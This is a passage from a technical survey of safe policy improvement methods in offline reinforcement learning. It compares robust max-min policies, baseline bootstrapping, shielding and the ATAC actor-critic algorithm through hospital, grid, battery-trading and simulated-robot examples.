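Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, report that the 2016 proof works only under a restriction on the policies, and they give a proof without that restriction. They show that even checking that one given policy can't fall short of another by more than a stated amount is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. They translate the formula into a decision problem in which the gap between two policies reaches its maximum only if the adversary's choices solve the formula. If the two policies share no uncertain transitions, the check is easy because each policy can be evaluated separately. This is the same case in which the separate-bounds test is exact.

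Another of their examples shows that checking only the most extreme models can miss cases where a new policy is worse than current practice. In hospital terms, suppose current practice repeats a treatment whenever it fails, and a new policy gives up after the first failure. If the treatment always works, nobody needs a second attempt, and if it never works, a second attempt is useless, so the two policies have equal returns at both extremes. In between, giving up is worse, and the loss is largest when the treatment fails about 54% of the time.

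The difficulty comes from sequences of decisions. With one decision per patient and no later consequences, the answer can be simple. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) considers data in which an unrecorded factor may have influenced both who received a treatment and how they fared, so the effect on each kind of patient is known only to lie within an interval. If nothing restricts the form of the policy, the one with the largest worst-case improvement keeps the baseline's decision wherever that interval contains zero. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) likewise computes an upper bound on a new policy's regret against a baseline such as the standard of care, and treats a negative bound as a guarantee of improvement.

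### The approximate algorithm

For longer problems, Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that sets the error bound $e(s,a)$ to zero for every action the baseline takes and leaves it unchanged for all other actions. The baseline then has the same return in every model in the modified set, so maximizing worst-case improvement reduces to an ordinary max-min problem, which the state-by-state recursion can solve.

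The adversary can now choose the worst plausible transitions only for actions that depart from the baseline. Baseline actions keep their estimated transitions. The resulting policy therefore departs from the baseline only in states where the new action looks better even under the worst plausible transitions. The separate-bounds test cannot mix policies state by state like this, because it accepts or rejects a whole policy.

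Petrik and colleagues give two reasons for treating the baseline's transitions as known. The baseline often produced the data, so its transitions are the best estimated. An error in a transition also often affects the baseline and the new policy alike, so it has little effect on the difference between their returns. Problem B illustrates the second reason. The operation is a baseline action, so the algorithm replaces its unknown value with the estimate. Any estimate adds the same amount to both returns, so the algorithm picks the better preparation.

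The algorithm has no safety guarantee, because the true model may lie outside the modified set. In Problem A, its choice depends on which model the charts better support. If the nominal model is $M_2$, the algorithm takes the return of current practice to be exactly 2 and switches everyone to the older drug, which loses 7 if $M_1$ is true. The max-min policy makes the same mistake. If the nominal model is $M_1$, the algorithm keeps current practice. A hospital could try to check the result against the original uncertainty set, but that is the hard computation just described. The separate-bounds test would be easier to compute but would reject many good policies.

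Conference reviewers of the paper by Petrik and colleagues questioned its algorithm's lack of a guarantee. One asked why the algorithm was better than solving the original max-min problem without the test, since that approach has no guarantee either, and suggested adding it to the experiments. Another asked whether the approximate policy could be arbitrarily worse than the exact one. The published paper gives no bound on the difference.

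### The website grid

The first simulation compares four methods. Two of them use the separate-bounds test and fall back on the baseline if a policy fails it.

| Method | Policy it computes | Separate-bounds test? |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | The best policy in the nominal model | No |
| Reward-adjusted | The best policy in the nominal model after a deduction from each reward for uncertainty | Yes |
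| Robust | The max-min policy | Yes |
| Approximate | The max-min policy for the modified set | No |

The problem is a simplified model of customers using a website. A grid of 12 columns and 3 rows represents the customer's situation, where the column is the stage of the interaction and the row is something like overall satisfaction. The reward depends only on the column. It rises to 3 in the fourth column, falls to −3 in the ninth and reaches 5 in the last, so the most profitable stages lie beyond a stretch of losses.

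The company has four actions, which move the customer left, right, up or down. Left and right moves fail 90% of the time in the first row, but only 20% and 30% in the other two, and a failed move puts the customer in a random column. The baseline is the policy that would be best if the company ignored the rows, so it doesn't account for the benefit of moving a customer out of the first row, which makes later left and right moves far more reliable.

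The data came from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. Petrik and colleagues plot each method's percentage improvement over the baseline, averaged over 40 runs, for up to 3,000 samples. The approximate algorithm clearly improved on the baseline even when the model errors were large, and with few samples it did much better than the other methods. The nominal method could do much worse than the baseline, especially with few samples. In an appendix, they call the reward-adjusted method extremely conservative.

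These results are better than the first reason for the approximation would suggest. Random data contain no more records of the baseline's actions than of any others, so the algorithm treated some transitions as exact even though its estimates of them were no more accurate than the rest. Its success here must have another cause, perhaps errors that affected both policies alike or the algorithm's caution about every departure from the baseline.

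Petrik and colleagues conclude that the algorithm "reliably computes policies that are safe", but a mean over 40 runs is weak evidence for this. Some runs can fall below the baseline even when the average is good, as happened with the lower-confidence-bound rule in the problem with 1,000 actions.

The size of the uncertainty set is also puzzling. The grid has 36 states and 4 actions, or 144 state-action pairs, so 3,000 samples spread evenly would give each pair about 21. At 95% confidence, the general error bound would then be about 1.8, and a bound of 2 allows every possible distribution. An adversary with that much freedom could make almost any departure from the baseline look bad, so the approximate algorithm would hardly ever leave the baseline. Since the algorithm did improve on the baseline, the experiment must have used a tighter error bound or counted samples differently. If the bound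 was tighter than the data justified, the true model may often have been outside even the original set.

### Battery trading

The second simulation is of energy arbitrage, or charging a battery when electricity is cheap and selling the power when it is expensive. At each step the operator sees the battery's charge, its remaining capacity and the current price, and decides how much to buy or sell. Each trade wears the battery down, so the reward is the money from the trade minus the cost of the lost capacity.

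Petrik and colleagues treat the battery's physics as known and price movements as uncertain, so they need to estimate only how prices move between 10 levels, instead of the transitions for about 1,000 state-action pairs. In the preprint, they get the baseline by solving the same problem with the 10 price levels merged into 3. They also note that low prices appear in the data more often than high ones, so the model is much more accurate at some prices than at others.

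Over 5 runs, the approximate algorithm gave the best results in most cases. It followed the baseline at prices where the model was uncertain and departed from it where the model was accurate. The size of the advantage is unclear because the plot's vertical axis runs from −0.20 to 0.15 but is labeled in percent. All the differences are well below 1% if the label is correct, but a hundred times larger if the axis shows fractions.

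Unlike in the hospital problem, prices in the battery problem move the same way whatever the operator does, so each recorded price change is equally good evidence about every policy. Departing from the baseline is therefore no less certain than following it. A reviewer doubted that one could realistically know the transitions under the baseline's actions in an energy market. The approximation is indeed odd here because, at a rare high price, the algorithm treats the next price as known if the battery follows the baseline and as uncertain otherwise, even though the next price doesn't depend on that choice.

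The modified set therefore works as a penalty for departing from the baseline at prices with few records, rather than as a description of what the data leave uncertain about prices. The experiment suggests that this penalty is useful, but it is weaker evidence about worst-case improvement itself. A faithful version would require the adversary to choose one price process for all actions and all levels of charge. Much of the price uncertainty would then cancel between the two policies, as the operation's value does in Problem B.

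The robust method in both simulations is the max-min policy with the separate-bounds test, so its curves don't show how the max-min policy performs without the test. For the battery problem, the published paper says only that a robust MDP "with no baseline policy performed similarly to directly solving the simulator", which is the nominal method. Planning for the worst case brought little benefit over ignoring the uncertainty, and in most cases both did worse than the approximate algorithm. The paper includes no curve for this comparison and doesn't report whether the max-min policy fell below the baseline. For the grid, where the nominal method did fall below the baseline, Petrik and colleagues report no result for max-min without the test.

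## Grid-world and random-problem comparisons of safe policy improvement methods

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, plotted results for the max-min policy without the separate-bounds test, results that the 2016 graphs omit. They compared this policy with the nominal optimum, two other cautious methods and their new method. On a small grid, the max-min policy often did far worse than the baseline. With the test and a fallback to the baseline, the max-min method never departed from the baseline.

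### Baseline bootstrapping

The new method, baseline bootstrapping, changes the baseline only where there are enough records. The user sets a threshold $N_\wedge$. If a state-action pair occurs fewer than $N_\wedge$ times in the data, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability in that state goes to whichever action with enough records has the highest estimated return. Suppose physicians give four drugs to 10%, 40%, 30% and 20% of patients, the estimated returns are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and only the second and third drugs have enough records. The new policy gives the first drug to 10% of patients, the fourth to 20%, and the third to the other 70%. The fourth drug has the highest estimated return, but it has too few records for the policy to use it more often.

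A relaxed version lets the hospital give a poorly recorded drug less often than the baseline does, but never more often. Here the hospital would drop the first drug and give the third to 80% of patients. The relaxed version has no safety proof, but it did better than the original in most of the tests.

Both versions come from a problem that Laroche and colleagues state in terms of worst-case improvement:

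$$\max_{\pi} \; J_{\hat M}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} \left[J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_B)\right] \ge -\zeta$$

The new policy's return must not fall more than a tolerance $\zeta$ below the baseline's in any plausible model. The best policy that meets this condition is the one with the highest return in the nominal model, not the one with the largest guaranteed gain. In the two-offer problem, maximizing worst-case improvement left the company's mixture unchanged. With a tolerance of 0.01 purchases per customer, the company could raise offer 2's share from 10% to about 18.5%.

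Checking the constraint for longer problems is the same hard computation as before. Baseline bootstrapping avoids it by searching only among policies that copy the baseline on poorly recorded pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy $\pi$ satisfies the inequality in the true model with

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \left[J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_{\hat M}(\pi_B)\right]$$

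where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return. The proof treats each stretch in which the policy follows the baseline through poorly recorded pairs as one long step. Because the baseline produced the data, the records show where these stretches lead, even if no single pair within them has many records.

The company's decision depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 200, the company would keep its mixture, since it has only 100 records of offer 2. With a threshold of 50, it would send everyone offer 2, even though offer 2 could still be worse, given the data.

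### A grid with one goal

The first test uses a 5-by-5 grid. The learner starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner, and nothing before that. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the best policy has a return of 0.6, equivalent to reaching the goal in about 10 steps. The baseline is a fixed random policy with a return of 0.4, or about 18 steps.

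Laroche and colleagues used the baseline to generate datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, each ending at the goal. They trained a policy with each method, computed its return in the true grid, and repeated the whole procedure 100,000 times. For each method, they plot the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%, which shows how poorly the method can do with an unlucky dataset.

One competitor, high-confidence policy improvement, learns a policy from part of the data and mixes it with the baseline in various proportions. It uses the rest of the data to compute a lower bound on each mixture's return, giving more weight to recorded trajectories that the mixture would have produced more often, and selects the mixture with the highest bound. The reward-adjusted method subtracts $\kappa/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ from each estimated reward, for some constant $\kappa$.

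| Method | Average return | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal optimum | Above the baseline, far from the best | Very poor, at times even with large datasets |
| High-confidence test | Cautious with little data, slightly above the nominal optimum with more | Close to safe |
| Reward-adjusted, no fallback | Among the two highest | Below the baseline with small datasets |
| Max-min, no fallback | Below the nominal optimum | Too low to appear on the graph |
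| Max-min, with fallback | Same as the baseline | Same as the baseline |
| Baseline bootstrapping | Just behind the highest | Slightly unsafe only with 10 trajectories and a low threshold |
| Relaxed bootstrapping | Among the two highest | Above the baseline |

Laroche and colleagues found that the max-min policy stayed near the center of the grid, where the data were richest, instead of heading for the goal. Such a policy earns close to 0, well below the baseline's 0.4. Staying at the center resembles the older drug in Problem A, because its return is low but nearly the same in every plausible model. Part of the reason may be that the paper's uncertainty set also allows errors in the rewards. An adversary can then turn a poorly recorded step near the goal into a loss, so a well-documented return of 0 has the better worst case.

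Changing the confidence level made little difference when Laroche and colleagues tried ten values of $\delta$ from 0.05 to 1. This is because the term $2^{|S|}$ dominates the logarithm in the general error bound. With 25 states, going from 95% confidence to none narrows the bound by only 6%. At every setting, the method with its safety test returned the baseline unless it had at least 50,000 trajectories, more than any dataset in the comparison.

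The nominal optimum failed because it relied on a few lucky records, as it would with drug B's four charts. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large dataset may contain only one or two records of them.

Laroche and colleagues also collected data with a uniformly random policy instead of the baseline. With this data, the nominal optimum became safe at 100 trajectories, but the max-min policy's worst runs still scored too low to appear on the graph. Its failure on the grid therefore doesn't depend on how rarely the baseline takes certain actions. Baseline bootstrapping still outperformed the other methods, although it was not completely safe with 20 trajectories or fewer and a threshold of 10 or less.

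These comparisons favor the competitors in one respect, because Laroche and colleagues chose the competitors' settings using returns in the true environment, which a hospital could not do before deployment. The high-confidence test gave its best compromise at a confidence of only 10%. The reward-adjusted method worked well only at $\kappa = 0.003$, while the theoretical value is about 100. At 0.004 it avoided the goal, as max-min did, and at 0.002 it behaved like the nominal optimum.

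The tests omit the 2016 approximation, which treats transitions under the baseline's actions as exact. Because the baselines in these tests take every action with some probability, the approximation would have treated all transitions as exact and returned the nominal optimum. The tests therefore support a constraint on worst-case improvement, but none of the tested methods maximizes it.

### Random problems with good and bad baselines

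A single grid could suit one method by chance, so Laroche and colleagues also generated random problems, again with 100,000 runs. Each problem has 50 states according to the main text and 25 according to the appendix. Each of the four actions leads to one of four possible next states. The only reward is 1 for reaching a final state, chosen to be as hard to reach as possible.

To build a baseline, they started from the optimal values of the actions and made better actions more likely than worse ones. They then moved probability from the best action to others, in randomly chosen states, until the return fell to a target:

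$$J_{M^*}(\pi_B) = \eta\, J_{M^*}(\pi^*) + (1-\eta)\, J_{M^*}(\pi_{\text{uniform}})$$

At $\eta = 0.1$ the baseline is barely better than acting at random, and at $\eta = 0.9$ it is nearly optimal. The datasets contained 10 to 2,000 trajectories.

With the poor baseline, the nominal optimum and the reward-adjusted method did best, on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Almost any use of the data improves on a nearly random policy, and baseline bootstrapping was too cautious with little data. With the good baseline, the relaxed version had the highest average, ahead of the reward-adjusted method, the original version and the nominal optimum. In the worst 1% of runs, Laroche and colleagues judged only the two bootstrapping methods safe, allowing for the tolerance in the guarantee. They note that a loss equal to half the baseline's distance from the optimum is still a good result when the baseline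 is this strong. They add that the max-min policy seemed to avoid poorly recorded states frequently in these problems too.

A hospital with competent physicians is closer to the second case, with less to gain from a new policy and more to lose from a bad one.

Laroche and colleagues also adapted the method to a neural network that steers a simulated helicopter to a target. Positions never repeat exactly, so they replaced the count of records with a measure of how many similar records the data contain. Across 300 runs per setting, an ordinary network trained on the data did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. Bootstrapping improved the average at thresholds of 1 or more, and the worst 10% at thresholds of 8 or more. They did not test max-min on this task.

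### Penalizing uncertainty or restricting the policy

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) sorts safe policy improvement methods into two groups. Some lower the estimated value of actions with few records, then optimize without restricting the policy. This penalizes uncertain actions even if the baseline policy takes them. Others keep the estimates but limit how far the policy may move from the baseline. The groups correspond roughly to absolute and relative pessimism.

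The comparison left out max-min and the high-confidence test because earlier comparisons had found them uncompetitive. But one of the penalizing methods, R-MIN, is close to max-min. It assigns the worst possible value to any state-action pair with at most three records and uses the estimates for all the others. This amounts to max-min with an uncertainty set that allows any transition after a rarely tried action and only the estimated transitions after the rest. Another method, DUIPI, subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation of each action's value.

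Among the restricting methods were successors to baseline bootstrapping. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget in each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\left|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_B(a \mid s)\right| \le \epsilon$$

The policy can then make a small change to a poorly recorded action or a large change to a well-recorded one. Scholl and colleagues show that the original proof of the method's safety depends on a false assumption that the average uncertainty after a step is always less than $1/\gamma$ times the uncertainty before it. If a state leads to $n$ others with equal probability, its records are divided among them, and their uncertainty is at least $\sqrt{n}$ times as large. For any $\gamma$ above about 0.71, two successors are enough to break the assumption. Scholl and colleagues repaired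 the method by also requiring the new policy's estimated return, based on the returns observed in the data, to be at least as high as the baseline's in every state.

The comparison used 10,000 runs on random problems with a good baseline ($\eta = 0.9$) and on a river of 25 squares. On the river, a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but it returns to the start if it goes over. The baseline paddles toward the middle of the river and acts at random 10% of the time. Its return is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for acting entirely at random and 43.1 for the best policy.

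Penalizing methods generally had higher averages, especially with plenty of data. Restricting methods did better in the worst 1% of runs, most clearly when records were few. On the random problems, DUIPI overtook them as the data grew, but it did poorly on the river problem, where its variance estimates were unreliable. The best restricting method on both problems was a relaxed form of the budget that limits only increases in an action's probability, but it has no safety proof.

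An organization that cares about its average result over many such decisions could reasonably prefer a penalty. One that will deploy a single policy, which must not perform worse than current practice, has more reason to restrict the changes.

### How many records the guarantees require

In that comparison, Scholl and colleagues set the threshold for baseline bootstrapping on the river to 7 records. They also calculated that the theory would require 1,832,114 records for each state-action pair to guarantee that the new policy loses no more than 8, which is already a large share of the baseline's return. At the 95% confidence they state, the formula gives about 2.07 million; the published figure corresponds to 5% confidence.

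The theoretical threshold is therefore about 300,000 times the one that worked best. Even if the records were spread evenly over the river's 125 state-action pairs, reaching it would take about 260 million of them. With a threshold of 7, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is below roughly 4,300, before counting any estimated improvement, and no return on the river can exceed 80. The good test results are evidence that the method works on those problems, but not that the theorem's guarantee provided any protection.

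Scholl and colleagues then chose settings in which the guarantees were nontrivial. They tested the repaired budget method and DUIPI but excluded baseline bootstrapping, since it would have returned the baseline. The baseline now acted at random 20% of the time and earned 29.5.

| Records | Budget method, error bound from counts | Budget method, error bound from counts and variance | DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|
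| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 |
| Guaranteed return with 1,000,000 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 37.6 |

The upper rows give the average return in the worst 1% of runs. Even with a million records for only 25 squares, the budget method guaranteed no more than 21.5, well below the baseline. DUIPI's guarantee is much closer to its actual results, but it relies on approximating the variance and assuming that estimated values follow a normal distribution. Every guarantee held in every run, although Scholl and colleagues aimed for only 99%, which suggests that the bounds are too loose.

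An unknown baseline adds another requirement. A hospital has its charts but usually no list of the probabilities with which its physicians choose each drug. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate these probabilities from the data and prove that the tolerance grows by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

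where $N$ is the number of trajectories and the estimate adds $2\delta'$ to the probability of failure. On the 5-by-5 grid, keeping this addition below 0.1 with $\delta' = 0.05$ takes about 25 million trajectories. In their experiments, however, Simão and colleagues report little loss from using the estimate.

Part of the gap comes from the general error bound, whose logarithm grows in proportion to the number of states. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) derived a tighter bound by breaking each transition into a series of two-way branches. For the river, this bound reduces the requirement from 2.07 million records per pair to about 870,000. The reduction is much larger in problems with many states, because the logarithm in the new bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

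### Pooling records and shielding unsafe actions

Rectangular uncertainty sets do not account for shared causes, such as the resistant bacteria that make drug B fail. If resistance is equally common in moderate and severe patients, each record of one group is also evidence about the other. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) assumes such links are known and pools the records of all state-action pairs that follow the same distribution.

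The threshold and the guarantee stay the same, but each pair reaches the threshold sooner. If ten pairs with equal numbers of records share a distribution, each needs only a tenth as many records of its own. Engelen and colleagues also remove actions that cannot be optimal whatever the unknown probabilities are, which requires no data. They report that these techniques together reduce the data needed by "multiple orders of magnitude" in tests on five environments. A thousandfold reduction on the river would lower the requirement from 870,000 records per pair to 870, still more than 100 times the threshold that Scholl and colleagues used. Pooling works only if the hospital is right about the shared cause. If resistance is more common in severe patients, the pooled estimate is wrong for both groups, and more records won't correct it.

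Baseline bootstrapping protects patients only as well as current practice does, so if current practice is dangerous, the new policy may be too. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) changes the guarantee by adding a shield, a rule that removes certain actions before the improvement begins. The user must specify the unsafe states and the target states and know which transitions are possible, but doesn't need to know how likely they are.

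The shield uses an interval around each transition probability. For every action, it computes the chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities in the intervals and the best choices afterwards. It removes the action if this chance is below a set limit. The method applies max-min to this chance and a relative constraint to the return.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the half-width of each interval, as it did for the two offers, but the user must now divide the allowed chance of error among all the transitions. With 400 possible transitions and 95% confidence overall, 7 records give a half-width of 0.83, which excludes very little. A half-width of 0.05 takes about 1,900 records, far fewer than the improvement guarantee requires, although small errors in each step can add up over a long treatment.

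Galesloot and colleagues report that shielding improved both average and worst-case performance in most cases across four benchmarks, particularly with little data. With shielding, the improvement guarantee applies within the shielded problem. If the shield removes a treatment that physicians currently use, the new policy must use an alternative, even if the records contain no evidence that it earns a higher return.

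## Absolute and relative pessimism in the same deep learning algorithm

Methods that count records need a substitute for the counts when states never repeat exactly, as in the helicopter task. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) developed ATAC for such problems in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. ATAC uses neural networks and applies relative pessimism, optimizing a lower bound on the new policy's improvement over the logging policy. They also tested a variant that applies absolute pessimism, optimizing a lower bound on the return. The two versions differ in only one term of one loss function, so they allow a more direct comparison than the grid-world tests, where the methods differed in several ways at once.

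### The policy and the critic

ATAC trains a policy $\pi$, also called the actor, against a critic $f$. The critic's output $f(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The true value of that return is $Q^\pi(s,a)$. In the hospital example, $Q^\pi(\text{severe}, B)$ is the return for a severely ill patient who receives drug B this week and whatever the new policy prescribes from next week on.

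The records don't determine $Q^\pi$, because the new policy may use drugs in states where the physicians rarely did. Many critics therefore fit the data about equally well, and ATAC plans for a pessimistic one. This is the game against Nature again, except that the adversary picks a critic instead of a model. The game uses two quantities:

$$L(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\right]$$

$$B(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(s,a) - r(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[f(s',\pi)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

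Here $f(s,\pi)$ is the average of $f(s,a)$ over the actions $\pi$ might take in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward. The outer averages are over the states and actions that the logging policy visits, with earlier visits weighted more heavily.

For each recorded week, the relative loss $L$ compares the critic's value for the new policy's choice with its value for the physicians' choice. The Bellman error $B$ measures how inconsistent the critic is with the data. A patient's value this week should equal this week's reward plus the discounted value of next week's state. $Q^\pi$ always satisfies this, so $B(\pi,Q^\pi)=0$.

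Training alternates between two steps:

1. With the policy fixed, adjust the critic to minimize $L(\pi,f) + \beta B(\pi,f)$.
2. With the critic fixed, adjust the policy to maximize $L(\pi,f)$.

The weight $\beta \ge 0$ sets the degree of pessimism. A large $\beta$ makes the critic match the recorded rewards and transitions closely, which limits how pessimistic it can be. With a small $\beta$, the critic can fit this data poorly and make the new policy look worse than the logging policy.

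The absolute version replaces $L(\pi,f)$ in the first step with $f(s_0,\pi)$, the critic's estimate of the policy's return from the starting state $s_0$. It is a neural-network implementation of PSPI, an algorithm that some of the same researchers proposed in 2021 but did not test.

### Why the relative version is safe for every β

Suppose the data are unlimited, although they may leave out many actions that the physicians never tried. Suppose also that the critic can represent $Q^\pi$ for every candidate policy, and that the logging policy $\pi_B$ is a candidate. Then the trained policy earns at least as much as the logging policy for every value of $\beta$.

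The proof starts from a standard identity, the performance difference lemma:

$$(1-\gamma)\left[J(\pi) - J(\pi_B)\right] = L(\pi, Q^\pi)$$

It breaks the difference in return between two policies into one term per decision. Each term is the gain from having the new policy, rather than the physicians, choose this week's drug, given that the new policy makes all later choices in either case.

Let $f^\pi$ be the critic from the first training step. Because $Q^\pi$ has no Bellman error and $f^\pi$ minimizes the critic's loss,

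$$L(\pi,Q^\pi) = L(\pi,Q^\pi) + \beta B(\pi,Q^\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi,f^\pi) + \beta B(\pi,f^\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi,f^\pi)$$

The policy's score $L(\pi,f^\pi)$ is therefore a lower bound on its true improvement, up to the factor $1-\gamma$. The logging policy scores zero with any critic, since $L(\pi_B,f)$ compares its choices with themselves. The trained policy has the highest score of all candidates, so its score, and therefore its true improvement, is at least zero.

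This is the safety proof for worst-case improvement, with critics in place of models. In the absolute version, $f^\pi(s_0,\pi)$ is also a lower bound on the policy's return. But the last step fails, as it does for max-min, because a pessimistic critic can give the logging policy itself a very low score.

### What happens when β is small

At $\beta = 0$, the rewards and transitions no longer affect the critic. If the critic can represent a wide enough range of functions, then for any policy that departs from the logging policy, some critic assigns high values to the physicians' choices and low values to the new ones. In the relative version, every departure therefore scores below zero, and the best policy is to imitate the physicians. Cheng and colleagues describe imitation as the most pessimistic form of offline reinforcement learning. In the absolute version, a critic that equals zero everywhere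 minimizes the loss, so all policies score zero and the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

A variant of the two-offer problem shows what happens between the extremes. Suppose the company has unlimited records, with 90% of customers receiving offer 1 and 10% offer 2, and the purchase rates are exactly 0.50 and 0.30. The logging policy earns 0.48. Nothing happens after a customer's decision, so the Bellman error is the squared gap between the critic's value for an offer and its purchase rate, averaged over the records. If the critic's values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, both games have solutions that one can work out by hand:

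| $\beta$ | Relative: share getting offer 2 | Return | Absolute: share getting offer 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.480 | All shares tie | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 0.482 | 77.5% | 0.345 |
| 1 | 8.2% | 0.484 | 55% | 0.390 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 0.487 | 6.4% | 0.487 |
| 6 | 0% | 0.500 | 0% | 0.500 |

The relative version improves steadily on the logging policy as $\beta$ rises. At $\beta = 1$, the absolute version sends more than half of customers the worse offer, even though the company has unlimited records of both. This happens because the pessimistic critic reduces an offer's value by more when the policy uses that offer more. For the logging mixture, it reduces both values to 0, so a policy that earns 0.48 scores 0. If only 45% of customers get offer 1, that offer keeps a value of 0.25, and the mixture scores 0.11, the highest possible score.

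Above a $\beta$ of about 1.75, the two versions choose the same mixture. The critic's values no longer reach their floor of 0 near the best mixture, and the absolute version deducts least for uncertainty at the logging mixture. This doesn't happen with separate intervals for each offer, which made the lower-confidence-bound rule abandon the logging mixture. The Bellman error is an average over all the records, so the critic can't be very wrong about both offers at once. A large enough $\beta$ can therefore make absolute pessimism safe in this problem, but the company would have to know how large it must be.

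### The condition with limited data

With $N$ records, the estimated Bellman error of the true value function $Q^\pi$ is no longer exactly zero, and $\beta$ multiplies whatever error remains. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi_B) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + \frac{\beta V_{\max}^2\, d}{(1-\gamma)N}\right) + \varepsilon$$

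where $d$ measures how many different critics and policies the networks can represent, and $\varepsilon$ is the error from imperfect optimization. The first term shrinks as data accumulate. The second does so only if $\beta$ grows more slowly than $N$, so the guarantee for "every $\beta$" becomes a guarantee for every $\beta$ that is small compared with the number of records.

A policy that only matches the logging policy isn't very useful, so Cheng and colleagues also bound how far the learned policy can fall short of any other policy that the data cover well. This bound requires $\beta$ to grow in proportion to $N^{2/3}$, and the error shrinks at a rate of $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many records. They acknowledge that absolute pessimism has a similar guarantee when its setting is well chosen. The theoretical advantage of relative pessimism is that setting $\beta$ too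 small reduces only the improvement over the logging policy.

The bound on losses is as loose as the ones for baseline bootstrapping. With the experiments' $\gamma = 0.99$, and ignoring the constant hidden in the $O$, the first term is smaller than the largest possible return only if $N$ is more than 10,000 times $d$. If $d$ is roughly the number of weights in the networks, which is at least tens of thousands, this requires hundreds of millions of records. The theorem also doesn't cover the neural-network version, because its optimizer has no proven limit on $\varepsilon$, so experiments have to test whether that version is safe in practice.

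### The comparison on simulated robots

Cheng and colleagues tested both versions on D4RL, a public collection of datasets from simulated robots. In the halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d tasks, the robot earns rewards for moving forward. In the other tasks, a robotic hand manipulates a pen, hammers a nail, opens a door or moves a ball. D4RL scales the scores so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

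The rest of a dataset's name describes where the records came from. "Medium" records come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" records come from a mixture of such a policy and an expert. "Medium-replay" datasets contain everything recorded while the medium policy was training. The "human" datasets come from people controlling the hand.

For each dataset, Cheng and colleagues trained each version 10 times with different random seeds. A run began with 100 epochs of plain imitation, followed by 900 epochs of the game, at 2,000 updates per epoch. The critic's learning rate was 1,000 times the policy's, to keep the critic close to its pessimistic optimum as the policy changed. These are the median scores of the final policies on 11 of the 24 datasets:

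| Dataset | Logging policy | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| door-expert | 100.5 | 99.3 | 48.3 |
| relocate-expert | 101.6 | 99.4 | 74.3 |
| pen-expert | 105.7 | 136.2 | 97.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 40.6 | 53.3 | 36.8 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| hopper-medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
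| hopper-medium-replay | 14.9 | 102.5 | 102.1 |
| pen-human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
| relocate-human | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Eight of the 24 datasets contain human demonstrations or records derived from them, and both versions did worse than the logging policy on all eight. Among the other 16, the absolute version's median score was below the logging policy's on six, by 4 to 52 points, while the relative version's was below it on two, by 1 and 2 points.

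Five of the absolute version's six failures were on datasets with expert records. An expert is hard to beat, and if it always acts in much the same way, the dataset contains few examples of other behavior. The absolute version did much better on the replay datasets, whose records come from many successive policies, most of them poor. This matches the pattern Laroche and colleagues found with poor and good baselines.

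Unstable training caused part of the absolute version's poor results. Cheng and colleagues also saved nine policies during each run and reported the best one. By this measure, the absolute version's median rises from 46.5 to 83.0 on hopper-medium-expert and from 48.3 to 103.6 on door-expert, both above the logging policy. Of the six failures, only halfcheetah-medium-expert remains, at 41.6. However, choosing the best of nine policies requires trying them all.

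### How much depended on choosing β

Cheng and colleagues selected $\beta$ in a similar way. They trained each version with ten values from 0 to 256, ran the resulting policies in the simulator, and reported the results for the value that worked best for each version on each dataset. The scores in the table are therefore higher than an organization could expect without such trials. This selection should help the absolute version more, because it leaves out the results at settings where that version fails.

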